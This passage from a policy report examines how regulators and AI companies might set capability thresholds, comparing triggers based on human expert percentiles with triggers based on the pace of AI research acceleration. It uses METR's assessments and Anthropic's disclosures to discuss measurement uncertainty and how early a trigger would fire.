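For specialist skills, the stages could be percentiles of a profession or levels of rarity. A regulator might require planning when a model matches the median virologist and full safeguards when it matches the 90th percentile. Such stages work less well near the top of the range. If only 400 people in the world could design a certain weapon, that task would sit at about level 7.3 on Romero and colleagues' base-10 scale. No regulator could recruit enough of those people to check where a model ranked.

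### Triggers based on the rate of progress

A trigger based on the pace of AI research needs no comparison with humans. It suits a danger that can arise while models still lack a researcher's judgement. However, these triggers tend to fire late, because they measure progress that has already happened. OpenAI's lagging trigger requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If the company waits four months to be sure, AI will have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace.

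A trigger that requires AI to replace all researchers could come even later. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

The measurements are also imprecise. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's central conclusion. The same evidence could therefore put the acceleration above or below a trigger set at 2.

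The wording can then matter as much as the number. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure was already higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders could not settle the question because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

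Better tests may not solve this. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A company could get earlier warning by setting a first trigger at a lower rate. If the pace of research doubled from its normal level over a year, growing by the same percentage each month, a trigger at 1.5 times the normal pace would fire after about seven months. That would leave five months before the pace doubled, less than half the time needed to build safeguards that take a year. A trigger at 1.1 times the normal pace would leave more than ten months, but ordinary variation in test scores could set it off.
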